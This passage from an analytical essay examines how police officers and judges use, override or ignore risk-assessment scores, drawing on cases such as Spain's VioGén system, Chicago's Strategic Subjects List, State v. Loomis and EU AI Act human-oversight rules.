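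Even if the 95 per cent figure were accurate, it would not show automation bias, because careful officers will usually agree with a formula that is usually right. An officer can also influence the grade without overriding it, because she fills in the form. If she thinks a woman is in danger, she may record a doubtful answer as "yes", and the records will show that she accepted the resulting grade.

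A rule that lets officers raise a risk grade but not lower it protects a woman from an officer who doesn't take her seriously. But when protection is limited, each unnecessary increase takes officers' time from someone else, and officers can't offset it by lowering the grade of a safer case.

### Lobna Hemid and the 98 killings

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack at their home near Madrid. She went to the police, and an officer asked her 35 yes-or-no questions. Satariano and Toll Pifarré report that VioGén gave her a low risk grade and that the police accepted it. Her husband spent the night in custody and was free the next day. Seven weeks later he stabbed Hemid, 32, to death and then killed himself.

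Her case shows how a wrong grade can pass through human review, but not where the error began. The answers may have been incomplete, the formula may have given too little weight to what she said, or the officer may have had reasons for concern and not acted on them. Given everything the police could have known, her risk may also have been no higher than that of thousands of women whose partners never killed them.

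Satariano and Toll Pifarré also describe a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed with VioGén. In 55 of them, or 56 per cent, the grade had been negligible or low. This percentage is not VioGén's error rate, because it leaves out all the women who had the same grades and were not killed.

Suppose police grade 85,000 women as negligible or low risk and 15,000 as medium or above. These totals are invented. If 55 women in the first group and 43 in the second are killed, the rates are 0.6 and 2.9 per 1,000. Most of the women killed had lower grades, but women with higher grades were more than four times as likely to be killed, so the formula would have put the two groups in the right order. If 56,000 women had a lower grade and 44,000 a higher one, the same 98 killings would mean a rate of about 1 per 1,000 in both groups, and the grades would be useless.

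The Manchester figure of 1,702 missed attacks out of 1,917 looks similar but is more informative. The test sample also included 14,286 calls that no recorded attack followed, so researchers could compare the officers with chance and with a model. The Spanish review covers only killings, and only 98 of the at least 247 that had followed a VioGén assessment by 2024. If those 98 were not typical of the rest, even the 56 per cent figure would be misleading.

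VioGén also mainly predicts whether the man will assault the woman again, which is far more common than murder. Roughly 3 in 10,000 cases in the system were followed by a killing. Even in a grade with ten times that rate, about 997 in 1,000 women would not be killed. And if protection saved some women with high grades, the remaining killings will disproportionately be of women with low grades.

### A weak score or a misused one?

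None of this evidence shows police making a good risk score less accurate. The English officers had no score, and their mistakes came from a weak questionnaire, poor answers and poor use of the answers they had. The logistic regression in Manchester used the same answers and the officer's own grade, and it found 297 of the calls that came before an attack, while the officers found 215. The difference gives a rough idea of how much poor use of the answers contributed.

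In Spain the danger is that officers pass on a weak score without correcting it. That describes Lobna Hemid's case and may describe many of the 55 killings, but these cases don't establish how weak the score is. In a 2016 validation study, José López-Ossorio and colleagues, who work on the system, reported an AUC of about 0.7 over three months. That is better than the English officers did and above the average of 0.64 for tools that predict violence between partners. But the figure may be too high, as with other figures from a tool's own developers.

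If VioGén ranks cases that well, Spanish officers who kept its grade probably made fewer ordering errors than English officers who chose their own. No one has tested this directly. Comparing the two countries' figures can't show whether it is true, because the countries differ in what victims report, what police record and what protection follows. Researchers could test it fairly by computing a VioGén-style grade for English cases, or by asking Spanish officers to choose a grade before they see the computed one.

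### The ministry's defence and the revisions

The Interior Ministry says VioGén has helped save lives and curb serious assaults. Antena 3's *VioGén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo para incluir la violencia digital* reports that the ministry points to a fall of more than 20 per cent in killings of women by partners since official records began. That fall is weak evidence for the system because the records start in 2003, four years before VioGén, and Spain also changed its laws, courts and victim services in those years. The ministry would have a stronger case if it showed that killings fell more among women with high grades than among similar women just below the cutoff, who got less protection.

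Belén Crego, who leads the ministry's work on violence against women, has called the move to VioGén 2 very positive because it lets police manage cases faster and brings in more institutions. These are real advantages, but they don't show whether the grades are more accurate. In January 2026 a man killed a 33-year-old woman in Alhaurín el Grande, near Málaga, and La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (2026) reports that her grade had been low. The same cautions apply to her case as to the 55.

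A prosecutor who coordinates work on violence against women called VioGén 2 a "good" tool that October. But *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (Bolaños, 2026) also reports that the units that assess victims were overloaded in some places and did not yet exist in others. Better grades cannot make up for a shortage of people to act on them, but they matter more when there is one.

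The ministry has also been revising the questionnaire. In January 2026 Crego and Juan José López Ossorio, who leads the ministry's research on this violence, said they expected to add questions about attempted strangulation, assaults during pregnancy, digital abuse and threats to kill the couple's children, and to remove some questions that no longer help to predict violence. Their team was also looking for signs of imminent danger, such as patterns of control and critical events that might come shortly before a killing.

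Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, reports that in December the ministry was still preparing a new police assessment protocol after analysing dozens of killings and attempted killings. Spain had a caretaker government by then, so the next government will have to launch the protocol.

Data on killings alone can't show which questions to add, because they leave out the abusers who did not kill. For the same reason, 55 out of 98 isn't an error rate. A previous attempt to strangle a partner would be a strong warning sign if 40 per cent of the men who killed had made one and only 5 per cent of other abusers had. It would not be a warning sign if the figure were 40 per cent in both groups.

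The new questions also make it more important to decide what the grade should predict. López Ossorio calls strangulation the main indicator of lethal violence where there has already been physical violence. In Turner's English data, strangulation was associated with only 28 per cent higher odds of serious harm within a year, and threats to harm or kill the children were associated with 40 per cent lower odds. A formula fitted to repeat assaults might ignore those threats or lower the grade because of them, while a formula fitted to killings might rank a woman whose children had been threatened near the top. If VioGén combines both aims in one grade, an officer who sees "medium" won't know whether the woman faces a likely assault or a small chance of being killed, which may require different kinds of protection.

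## What judges and officers say they do with scores

Court and police records show that reviewers often depart from risk scores, but rarely show why. A judge who jails a defendant with a low score may distrust the score, have no treatment programme to offer or not have noticed the score. Researchers can try to separate these explanations by asking judges or watching them work, but this seldom reveals whether they put cases in the right order.

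For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled bail hearings in four large American courts. The video interviews took place between July 2022 and July 2023 and averaged 52 minutes. Esthappan also interviewed 46 prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers, and spent 50 hours observing one of the courts.

### Deciding in five minutes

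Court staff most often told Esthappan that hearings last about five minutes. One judge gets the reports only as the case begins. In three of the four counties, judges said a shortage of public defenders often left defendants with no lawyer to explain their circumstances. Many judges found scores most useful under these conditions, even if they doubted the scores' accuracy.

One judge said that when he sees a high score, he looks for the reason and decides whether he agrees with it, which is a sensible way to catch errors. But he also said that when he has rushed into court unprepared, he opens the file and goes straight to the score. So how carefully he checks a score depends on how busy he is rather than on how likely the score is to be wrong.

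Suppose two men have the same high score, and both files show that a court has since dismissed the pending charge that raised it. A judge reads the first man's file on a quiet morning and releases him. On a crowded afternoon, she looks only at the second man's score and sets bail he can't pay. The second man may then be in jail while a riskier defendant she saw on the quiet morning is free. Angelova and colleagues found no pattern in most of the errors made by low-skill bail judges. Uneven reading time could produce such errors, but no one seems to have tested this.

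Another judge found scores most useful when they were very high or very low, and not much help in between. But someone who scores 4 is riskier on average than someone who scores 3. A judge who treats the two scores alike has to rank those people using what little other information the hearing provides.

### Overriding a score because of the charge

Judges most often told Esthappan that they used their discretion when a score seemed to overstate or understate the danger. One judge described a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. The score was high, and the recommendation was the strictest conditions or electronic monitoring. The judge rejected it because the score came from a long criminal record. If most of that record was old, she may have been right. But the tools in all four courts already took age into account, so if she also treated the defendant's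 age as a reason for leniency, she was probably counting it twice.

Esthappan later watched the same judge decide six cases in half an hour, using a standard script. In the seventh, the defendant had a low score but faced a battery charge involving a gun with an extended magazine, which holds more bullets than usual. The judge interrupted the defence lawyer to order detention. The tool did not consider weapons, so the judge had information that the score left out. The gun may be a weak predictor of a new arrest of any kind, but it could matter a great deal if the aim is to prevent a killing.

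A third judge advised trusting the tool for anyone you already plan to release without conditions, because its data are better than your gut feeling. The same judge advised departing from the tool when what you see doesn't match it. This is close to selective adherence. If a judge follows a score only when she already agrees with it, the score can't correct her mistakes.

### Scores as cover

Judges also said they feared blame. In one county they had a "newspaper rule", which meant not making a decision today that would put you in the paper tomorrow. Another judge's worst nightmare was that someone released on a lower bond would hurt somebody. Judges in two of the counties had to stand for re-election. Esthappan found no comparable pressure over harmless people who stayed in jail.

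A judge can shift some of the responsibility for a decision by citing a score. One judge admitted doing this to justify setting bond for a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up. In the court that Esthappan observed, most hearings began with the judge announcing that a statistically validated tool guided the decisions. When the score didn't support their decision, judges said they were deciding "despite" it and gave a brief reason.

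These interviews support Albright's explanation of the Kentucky bail records, which don't measure blame directly. They also suggest that court transcripts may overstate a score's influence, because a judge can decide first and cite the score afterwards.

Esthappan concludes that judges used scores selectively to justify harsh decisions. The evidence for this is mixed, since one judge cited a score to justify leniency against a victim's wishes. The interviews better support the narrower claim that a judge can override a low score for a weak reason with little risk to herself. She may then jail someone safer than a person she releases.

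### Nowhere to send people

A judge may agree with a score but be unable to act on it. Brandon Garrett and John Monahan studied this in Virginia, where the guidelines recommend alternatives to prison or jail for low scorers. For *Judging Risk*, they analysed 2016 sentencing records and surveyed the state's judges.

Judges gave an alternative sentence to 42 per cent of low scorers and 23 per cent of higher scorers. For low scorers, the rate ranged from 22 to 67 per cent between court districts and from 7 to 85 per cent between individual judges. (Some of the spread between judges probably comes from chance, because each one sentences fewer people than a whole district does.)

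In these records, judges gave 2,374 alternative sentences to people with a recorded score. Higher scorers got 941 of them, while 1,963 low scorers got none. As a rough comparison, if judges had given the same number of alternatives but followed only the score, all 2,374 would have gone to low scorers.

That doesn't mean all 941 were wrongly prioritized. A judge might send a man to drug treatment because he is likely to reoffend without it. The alternatives also differ. Nearly half of the low scorers who got one went to a local jail instead of a state prison, and only a fifth got treatment for drug or alcohol problems. A judge also can't use an open treatment place in another county.

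Between November 2017 and January 2018, the researchers surveyed all 161 judges who handle felony cases in Virginia, and 85 replied. Eight in ten thought the sentence for a drug or property offender should depend partly on the risk of another crime. But seven in ten rated the supply of sentencing alternatives, such as outpatient drug treatment, as less than adequate, and another 5 per cent called it virtually non-existent. Three quarters said having more alternatives would change how they sentenced. In one judge's area, people waited 13 weeks for a first interview with the local mental health service.

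The sentencing records partly support the judges' explanation, since sentences without jail were more common where treatment was easier to get. Garrett and Monahan also cite a survey of juvenile courts in four states that found judges were particularly likely to override recommendations when there were few places to send young people. Neither result proves that more services would change sentences, because areas that pay for more treatment may also have judges who believe in it more.

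Judges also override scores for reasons other than missing services. One Virginia judge wrote of paying very little attention to the score worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Training on the tool consisted of two slides in a presentation for new judges. Better training might persuade judges who distrust the score, but it would not help those who have no treatment place to offer.

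### A label that judges could not use

For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in five Pennsylvania counties, as well as probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission, about a tool that courts had started using in July 2020. The tool gave judges almost no information. Only two of the judges regularly looked at it, and neither could remember it changing a decision.

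The tool adds up points for facts such as age, sex and criminal record to produce a score from 0 to 18, but the judge doesn't see the score. If the score is in the low-risk or high-risk range, the sentencing form shows "Additional Information", which means the judge should consider ordering a report on the person's background. For scores in between, the form shows "NA".

The safest and the riskiest people get the same label, "Additional Information". Suppose a judge has one place on a treatment programme and two defendants with that label, one with a score near 0 and the other near 18. The label doesn't help her choose between them. If she assumes it is a warning, as one judge suggested some might, she could treat the safer defendant more harshly than a riskier one marked "NA".

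This odd design was a compromise. In 2010 the state legislature ordered the sentencing commission to create a tool. Between 2017 and 2019 the commission received more than 100 public submissions, most of them hostile. In response it removed the most controversial features, including the display of risk scores. Campaigners saw the weaker tool as a partial victory, but it gave judges a recommendation that few of them found useful.

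Judges already had habits about when to order background reports, and nearly half found the reports unhelpful. Several did not know where on the form to find the tool's label. One judge did not believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge while Pruss was interviewing them. The commission's plan to train judges coincided with the start of the pandemic. Another judge was attending an online training session during their interview.

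Following the label could also have done harm. A background report can take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant may spend that time in jail. One judge refused to make people wait there for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so". Probation officers had feared they would get more requests for reports than they had the staff to write.

Pruss takes part in campaigns against this kind of technology, and two members of a group that opposes life imprisonment helped her plan the interviews. This may have influenced the questions she asked and how she interpreted the answers. But the sentencing commission's data support her main finding, because judges did not change how often they ordered reports after the tool was introduced. Her sample may overstate how much judges use the tool, because those who agreed to talk, out of the 86 she approached, were probably more interested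 in risk tools than most.

She argues that the evidence from Pennsylvania and other states supports abolishing risk tools. The Pennsylvania evidence is weak support for such a broad conclusion because the state's tool was unusually uninformative. Judges who ignored it lost almost no information that could have helped them order cases correctly.

### Where self-reports mislead

Pruss's interviews also give reasons to doubt what judges say about themselves. Nine of the 15 volunteered that judges don't want anyone telling them what to do, but did not think this applied to themselves. Seven said their own sentencing was better than other judges'.

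Judges can truthfully say that they usually follow a tool's recommendations even if they often override one kind. Esthappan cites a national survey by Matthew DeMichele and colleagues in which 79 per cent of judges said that their decisions always or often matched a pretrial tool's recommendations. Many of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study could truthfully have said the same, because the group followed about 82 per cent of recommendations overall, but they overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain.

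Judges may also be unaware of what influences them. Participants in Green and Chen's second experiment gave risk more weight after seeing a score, apparently without noticing. A judge asked why she jailed a defendant with a low score may sincerely mention the lack of treatment places, even if the defendant's manner in court influenced her most.

Judges' accounts that make them look bad deserve more trust than flattering ones. One judge admitted that he skips the file when he is late, and another admitted citing scores to justify unpopular decisions. Neither had an obvious reason to make this up. But their admissions don't show how often they do these things or how many other judges do the same. Esthappan recruited some judges through court administrators, which may have made them more guarded.

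### Resistance that records may not show

Field observation can reveal behavior that officials might not admit to in an interview. Sarah Brayne studied Los Angeles police officers who used PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen, and Angèle Christin studied judges and prosecutors who used a pretrial risk tool. According to Pruss, both researchers found that officials felt threatened by the technology because managers could use it to monitor their work and limit their discretion. Some officials stalled, and others manipulated the data to make the system useless.

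Brayne and Christin also argue that these technologies can move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation. Esthappan cites their work and earlier research on probation as evidence that court staff sometimes adjust what they enter into a tool until the score fits their opinion.

If one pretrial officer records a man's housing as unstable on doubtful evidence, and a colleague would have recorded it as stable, his place in the ranking depends on which of them interviewed him. As with VioGén's questionnaire, the records would show no override.

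Pruss found that probation officers had great freedom in writing background reports in the Pennsylvania counties where these reports included a separate risk assessment. In one county, the officers recommended a specific sentence. A study that counted only judges' overrides would miss the officers' influence.

Fear of monitoring doesn't explain why the Pennsylvania judges ignored their tool. Managers there weren't using it to check on judges, and most judges wanted more data when sentencing. Several disliked any limit on their discretion, but most supported using risk tools at some stage of a case.

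### Chicago's list of people at risk

Confusion about a score's purpose had more serious consequences in Chicago, where police commanders received a list of people at risk of gun violence with almost no instructions for using it. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the first version of this Strategic Subjects List for RAND, a research organisation. They compared people on the list with similar people who were not, held 43 interviews with commanders or their deputies across all 22 police districts, and watched 48 presentations at meetings where commanders account for crime in their areas.

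The model behind the list predicted who would be murdered. For each person, it counted how many of the people arrested with them later became homicide victims. It also counted indirect links, where someone arrested with that person had been arrested on another occasion with a later victim. Recent links counted for more. In March 2013 the department put 426 people on the list.

The list of 426 people was meant to include the 20 highest scorers in each district, plus everyone in the city with the maximum score, so it did not simply contain the 426 highest scorers. A man in a quiet district could make the list with a score that would have been too low in a violent one. A central police unit also changed the list based on its own intelligence, but the researchers did not test whether those changes improved the ranking.

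Only three of the 426 people on the list were killed in the following year, and the city's other 402 homicide victims were not on it. If the police had chosen 426 people at random from everyone with at least one link to a homicide victim, the list would probably have included one or two who were killed.

The department left commanders to decide what to do about each person on the list. The list did not come up in 69 per cent of the presentations the researchers watched. In most districts, commanders simply told officers to contact the people on it, either by visiting them at home or by approaching them if they happened to see them. One district had a formal programme in which the commander and someone from a non-profit group visited people to warn them that they were in danger.

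Being on the list could therefore lead to a warning and an offer of help, more attention from patrols, or nothing, depending on the district. At some meetings, senior officers suggested finding ways to detain people on the list for longer, even though the model predicted who would be killed. A man whose friends keep getting shot may need help to move away, while a man who is planning a shooting needs to be stopped. The list did not distinguish between the two, so officers could not use it to decide whom to help first or whom to stop first.

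People on the list were about 50 per cent more likely than similar people to have a recorded contact with police, but no less likely to be shot or killed. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched group. The study's standard error implies the true ratio could be from about 1.2 to 6.7.

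Police told Saunders and colleagues that they looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. This would explain why the extra contact with police did not account for the arrests. It also means someone on the list could be more likely to be caught than an equally dangerous person who was not. Alternatively, the police attention may have provoked more shootings. The researchers thought this unlikely but could not rule it out, partly because they knew the date of the shooting for only five of the nine arrests.

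Homicides in the city fell by about four a month after the list appeared. But the researchers found similar falls when they repeated the analysis with false start dates in the preceding months, so the list probably didn't cause the drop. John Hollywood, one of the researchers, blamed poor implementation more than the idea of predictive policing, according to Fortune (2016). The pilot can't show whether he was right, because most districts never tried a definite plan for preventing violence.

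The developers reported that later versions of the model predicted better, and that 29 per cent of the top 400 people were involved in gun violence within 18 months. But the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) criticised the programme. By then the models were predicting whether someone would be a "party to violence", meaning either the victim or the offender in a shooting, so a high score still did not show which of the two was likely.

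The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the scores and risk categories were unreliable, that officers lacked proper training and that there were too few controls on who could see the data. According to the Community Resource Hub's summary of the review, people may also have faced consequences for arrests that never led to a conviction, and the department had no long-term plan for the models. Police had spent ten years and $3.8 million in federal grants on them. The Chicago Sun-Times' *CPD decommissions ‘Strategic Subject List’* (2020) reports that the department had quietly stopped using the list the previous November.

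### Little chance to learn from mistakes

Chicago's commanders also got little feedback on how they used the list. Senior officers discussed it and gave guidance in fewer than one in five presentations, and Saunders and colleagues saw no sign that anyone later checked whether commanders had followed the guidance. A commander whose officers visited everyone on the list could not tell whether the visits helped.

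More than half of the judges Pruss interviewed wanted information the tool didn't provide, such as which sentences reduce reoffending. Without it, a judge can sentence hundreds of people and never learn which facts about them deserved her attention.

The feedback judges get can be misleading. Suppose a judge releases 200 people before trial. Thirty of them miss court or are arrested again, and one of those 30 commits a violent crime that makes the news. The judge hears about him, but probably not about the 170 who caused no trouble. If he was unemployed, she may start to see unemployment as a warning sign, although many of the 170 were unemployed too.

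Lin and colleagues' experiment with feedback suggests that a judge might not learn to rank defendants even if she heard all 200 outcomes. To learn which facts matter, she would need to compare outcomes across many similar defendants, and she can hardly do that from memory between five-minute hearings.

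## Rules and designs meant to improve human review

Reviewers who have five minutes per case and seldom learn the outcome are unlikely to correct their own habits. Courts and legislatures have tried to help by setting rules for using scores, and researchers have suggested changes to forms, screens and procedures. But a remedy for one error can make another worse. For example, anything that discourages overrides will stop some that come from noise, but also some that come from good information the reviewer has and the score lacks.

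### The warnings in *State v. Loomis*

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether a judge had violated Eric Loomis's right to due process by considering his COMPAS scores at sentencing. It upheld the sentence but set conditions for using the tool in future. Under the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, any report that gives a judge COMPAS scores must warn her that:

- the tool's owner has kept the weights secret
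- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often
- nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population
- its makers did not develop it for sentencing

These warnings should stop judges from giving the score too much weight, but they don't specify the right weight. Suppose two defendants have correctly estimated risks of 60 and 50 per cent. A judge who discounts both by a quarter gets 45 and 37.5 per cent, so the order stays the same. If she remembers the warnings only for the first defendant, she gets 45 and 50 per cent and ranks the safer defendant as the riskier one.

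The court also requires the judge to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. This requires more than a judge's presence, but she can easily comply by citing facts that the score already counts, so the same evidence can be counted twice even when the reasons are legally independent. Loomis's judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record, his history on supervision and the risk tools. The COMPAS report had included questions about how often he had been arrested, charged while on probation and returned to custody.

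The judge who sentenced Loomis had never seen most of the warnings. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence partly because he said he would have imposed the same one without the score. Judges can nearly always say this, and some may be wrong. Participants in Green and Chen's experiment didn't seem to notice that a score had changed how they made decisions.

The limits on use are also hard to apply when diversion programmes have few places. A judge must not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison, but may use it to help divert low-risk offenders from prison. If a programme has one place left and two offenders are otherwise equal, a judge who uses the score to fill it is also using the score to decide who goes to prison.

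Two justices wrote separately about how judges should use the score. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack said that a judge may consider it but not rely on it, though it would be difficult to tell from a transcript which the judge had done. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. This would be the most demanding rule, but she also complained that the Supreme Court itself got few answers when it asked how COMPAS worked, and a trial judge with a full list of cases would be unlikely to get more.

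None of the main court studies tested whether such warnings improve decisions. A state could test this fairly cheaply by including the warnings in a random half of reports. It could then compare sentences, and later offences by the people released, between cases with and without the warnings.

### What European and British law asks of a reviewer

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. The exception requires this evidence but sets no standard for how well the official must use it.

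The Act allows other tools that predict offending or victimisation but classes many of them as high-risk, which makes them subject to Article 14 on human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. The fuller text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya also requires that they be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case.

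These clauses require a reviewer to have knowledge and the power to override the score. They do not require her overrides to improve on the score, and an officer who can override it but never does would not breach them for that reason alone. Article 14 also mentions only one of the two errors, automation bias, which is relying too much on the score. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study mostly erred by departing from the score, and a reminder about automation bias might encourage them to depart from it more often.

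Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that the Act makes the companies that provide the systems mainly responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. They argue that this doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider doesn't control how much time a judge has to review each case.

Nobody can yet measure what Article 14 does in practice, because the high-risk duties have not started. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The earlier date applies to uses such as policing and justice, and the later one to AI in regulated products. It may also be debatable whether a simple points tool counts as an AI system under the Act.

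Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". A person affected by a significant decision of this kind generally has a right to learn about it, contest it and ask for human intervention. The Act has parallel rules for the police, with some exceptions. Anyone deciding whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

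An officer who approves every computed grade without reading the file would probably fail this test, but one who reads every file would pass even if they then put the wrong victims first. The rule is meant to determine who gets legal safeguards, not to measure how well officers rank cases. It also has little effect on the English domestic abuse grades described earlier, because officers choose those themselves.

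### Can a duty of human review make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021), who ran the vignette experiments with Yiling Chen, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green surveys 41 policies and argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. In Green's view, the promise of a human check makes a poor tool look safe enough to adopt, and if the tool fails, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the reviewer.

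*Loomis* fits this argument well. The court knew that nobody had validated COMPAS in Wisconsin and that its makers had not built it for sentencing. It could have required a validation study first, but it allowed the tool and asked judges to keep these problems in mind.

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) cite experimental research by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. But child-welfare staff in Allegheny County did notice wrong scores.

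Green would move the main check from the reviewer to the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review both, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval. This process would probably have stopped a tool like Pennsylvania's, whose label gave judges almost no useful information. It would help judges less if their court already has a reasonable score, because they still have to decide when to depart from it.

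The main reply is that human discretion protects individual justice, which is distinct from accuracy. Individual justice means assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. Binns (2022) defends this idea in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, likewise sees a conflict between the law's commitment to individualised justice and algorithms whose authority comes from patterns in populations.

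Geddes's argument is a good reason for a person to decide how much punishment someone deserves. It is a weaker reason to let an officer reorder a list of victims, because she must compare them to choose who gets the last protection place. The argument may even count against giving judges a score at all. Binns also warns that individual justice can itself be unequal if some people get careful human judgement and others don't. This would happen if a judge read one man's file but only the next man's score.

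### Rules or standards

Legal scholars describe a similar choice between rules and standards. Under a rule, certain facts determine the result, while under a standard, the judge decides how to weigh a given set of factors. Harris County, Texas, uses both for misdemeanour bail, according to *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* Under a court-approved settlement, most defendants get prompt, automatic release. In more serious cases, a magistrate may require a secured bond only if there is clear and convincing evidence that the defendant is a flight risk or a risk to public safety.

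The researchers studied 22,361 of those more serious cases, decided by 21 magistrates. For each magistrate, they looked for a short decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions about recorded facts) that would reproduce the magistrate's decisions. For 17 of the 21, a tree matched at least 85 per cent of the decisions. But the researchers had first removed about 18 per cent of all cases because none of their good models could predict them. A tree that matches 85 per cent of the remaining cases matches only about 70 per cent of the full set.

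The magistrates also seemed to follow different rules. In cases with similar recorded facts, a single magistrate made the same decision 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. Facts missing from the data would lower both figures, so the gap between them is better evidence than either figure alone. Models of one pair of magistrates gave different decisions in 94 per cent of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger.

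Under a standard, therefore, magistrates may not give defendants much individual attention. Each magistrate may just apply a private rule, so that a defendant's treatment depends on who is on duty. A single public rule would remove these differences in ordinary cases, and the court could keep a standard for kinds of case it names in advance, such as those with errors in the record.

Magistrates could all use the same rule and still rank defendants badly. The study models magistrates' decisions but not what defendants did afterwards, so it can't show whose rule ranks people best. If every magistrate gave too much weight to the current charge, for example, they would agree with one another but detain the wrong people.

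### Written reasons and a supervisor's approval

Requiring judges to write a reason for each override should discourage overrides that come from noise, because judges have to think of something to write. In Kentucky, "flight risk" was a sufficient reason, and a requirement that easy to meet would deter few judges. If only overrides need a reason, agreeing with a wrong score also becomes easier than overriding it.

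Written reasons are probably more useful for finding bad data. Harris County's magistrates record their reasons on a form, whether or not the decision is unusual. With those forms, the researchers could explain all 100 of the unusual decisions they sampled. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. A tool that counted that missed date as a warning sign would have overstated his risk, and the court could correct the record for the next judge.

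The reasons given on the forms can also prove little. In one case, the magistrate's own notes on an assault are followed by a paragraph of legal wording about clear and convincing evidence that could appear on any form. A better form might ask which fact the reviewer relied on and whether the score already includes it, which would at least make double counting visible.

Supervisor approval adds a second person who can reject a weak override. Lee and colleagues point out that the Allegheny County staff who noticed wrong scores needed this approval for every override. The requirement therefore doesn't always stop people from correcting a mistake. But the Allegheny study had no comparison group that could override without approval, so it can't show whether approval helped.

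Supervisors may see only what the reviewer writes down. They also fear blame themselves, and may approve harsh overrides more readily than lenient ones. Green lists both written justification and supervisor approval as ideas that still need evaluation, and none of the court or police studies covered earlier compared overrides with and without these requirements.

A target for the number of overrides would be a poor way to improve review. Wisconsin's corrections department told staff to expect to disagree with a score in about 10 per cent of cases, according to the *Loomis* opinion. An officer could match that figure whether the overrides corrected errors or introduced them.

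### Overrides in one direction only

Some agencies may want to let officers raise a grade but not lower it, as VioGén apparently does. An example shows how this rule changes the grades and who gets protection when the number of places is fixed.

Suppose police have 100 cases and can protect 20 victims. A formula grades 20 cases high risk, 30 medium and 50 low. Officers have information that justifies raising six cases from medium to high and ten from low to medium. They have equally good information for lowering six from high to medium and ten from medium to low.

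Given all the evidence, the risk of another assault is 0.15 in each of the six cases that officers would lower from high, 0.40 in each of the other 14 high cases, and 0.30 in each of the six cases that officers would raise to high. The last column shows the expected number of harms reached, as in the earlier example. When 26 cases are graded high, the figure is based on police allocating the 20 places among them at random.

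| Overrides allowed | High | Medium | Low | Expected harms reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 30 | 50 | 6.5 |
| Up and down | 20 | 30 | 50 | 7.4 |
| Up only | 26 | 34 | 40 | 6.4 |

Every upward override in this example is correct, yet the one-way rule does slightly worse than allowing no overrides, because the six safest cases keep their high grade and take places from people in more danger. With six more places, police would reach all 26 cases and 8.3 expected harms, but most of the gain would come from the extra places. Police could also re-rank the 26 cases using the officers' information and get back to 7.4 expected harms, but that amounts to allowing downward overrides.

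The one-way rule makes more sense if officers are bad at recognising safe cases. Suppose the six cases they want to lower have a risk of 0.40, like the rest of the high group. Overrides in both directions would still reach 7.4 expected harms, but upward overrides alone would now reach about 7.5, and the formula without overrides would reach 8.0. A police force would need to know how good its officers' upward and downward overrides are before choosing the rule, and none of the studies of VioGén and the English forces tested the rule in the field.

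For bail, an equivalent rule might allow only lenient overrides. It would have blocked the 3,784 harsh overrides in Angelova and colleagues' data, and it would also have kept a judge from acting on a credible threat that the score left out.

### Judging before seeing the score

A reviewer who records her own estimate before seeing the score can't anchor that estimate on it. Green thinks the practice can help, but the vignette experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it improves accuracy. None of the main court and police studies seems to have tested it in the field.

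Having judges record their own estimates before they see the score might be worthwhile for the records alone. Suppose a judge agrees with the score in 80 of 100 cases. If she had already reached the same view in 70 of those 80, the score changed her mind in at most ten. A court could not tell these cases apart without her first estimates. It could also use them to check whether the cases in which she moved towards the score turned out better than those in which she kept her first estimate.

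If judges must record their own estimate before seeing the score, a judge in a five-minute hearing may just enter a guess to get past the first screen. A court that wanted to try this rule could start with decisions that judges make from paper files, as in Utah, where staff could withhold the score until the judge has recorded an estimate.

### Showing a probability, or how uncertain it is

If the tool is well calibrated, showing the probability would reveal the order of cases that broad labels hide. A reviewer who sees 27 per cent for one case and 24 per cent for another can also tell that a modest piece of private information could reverse their order.

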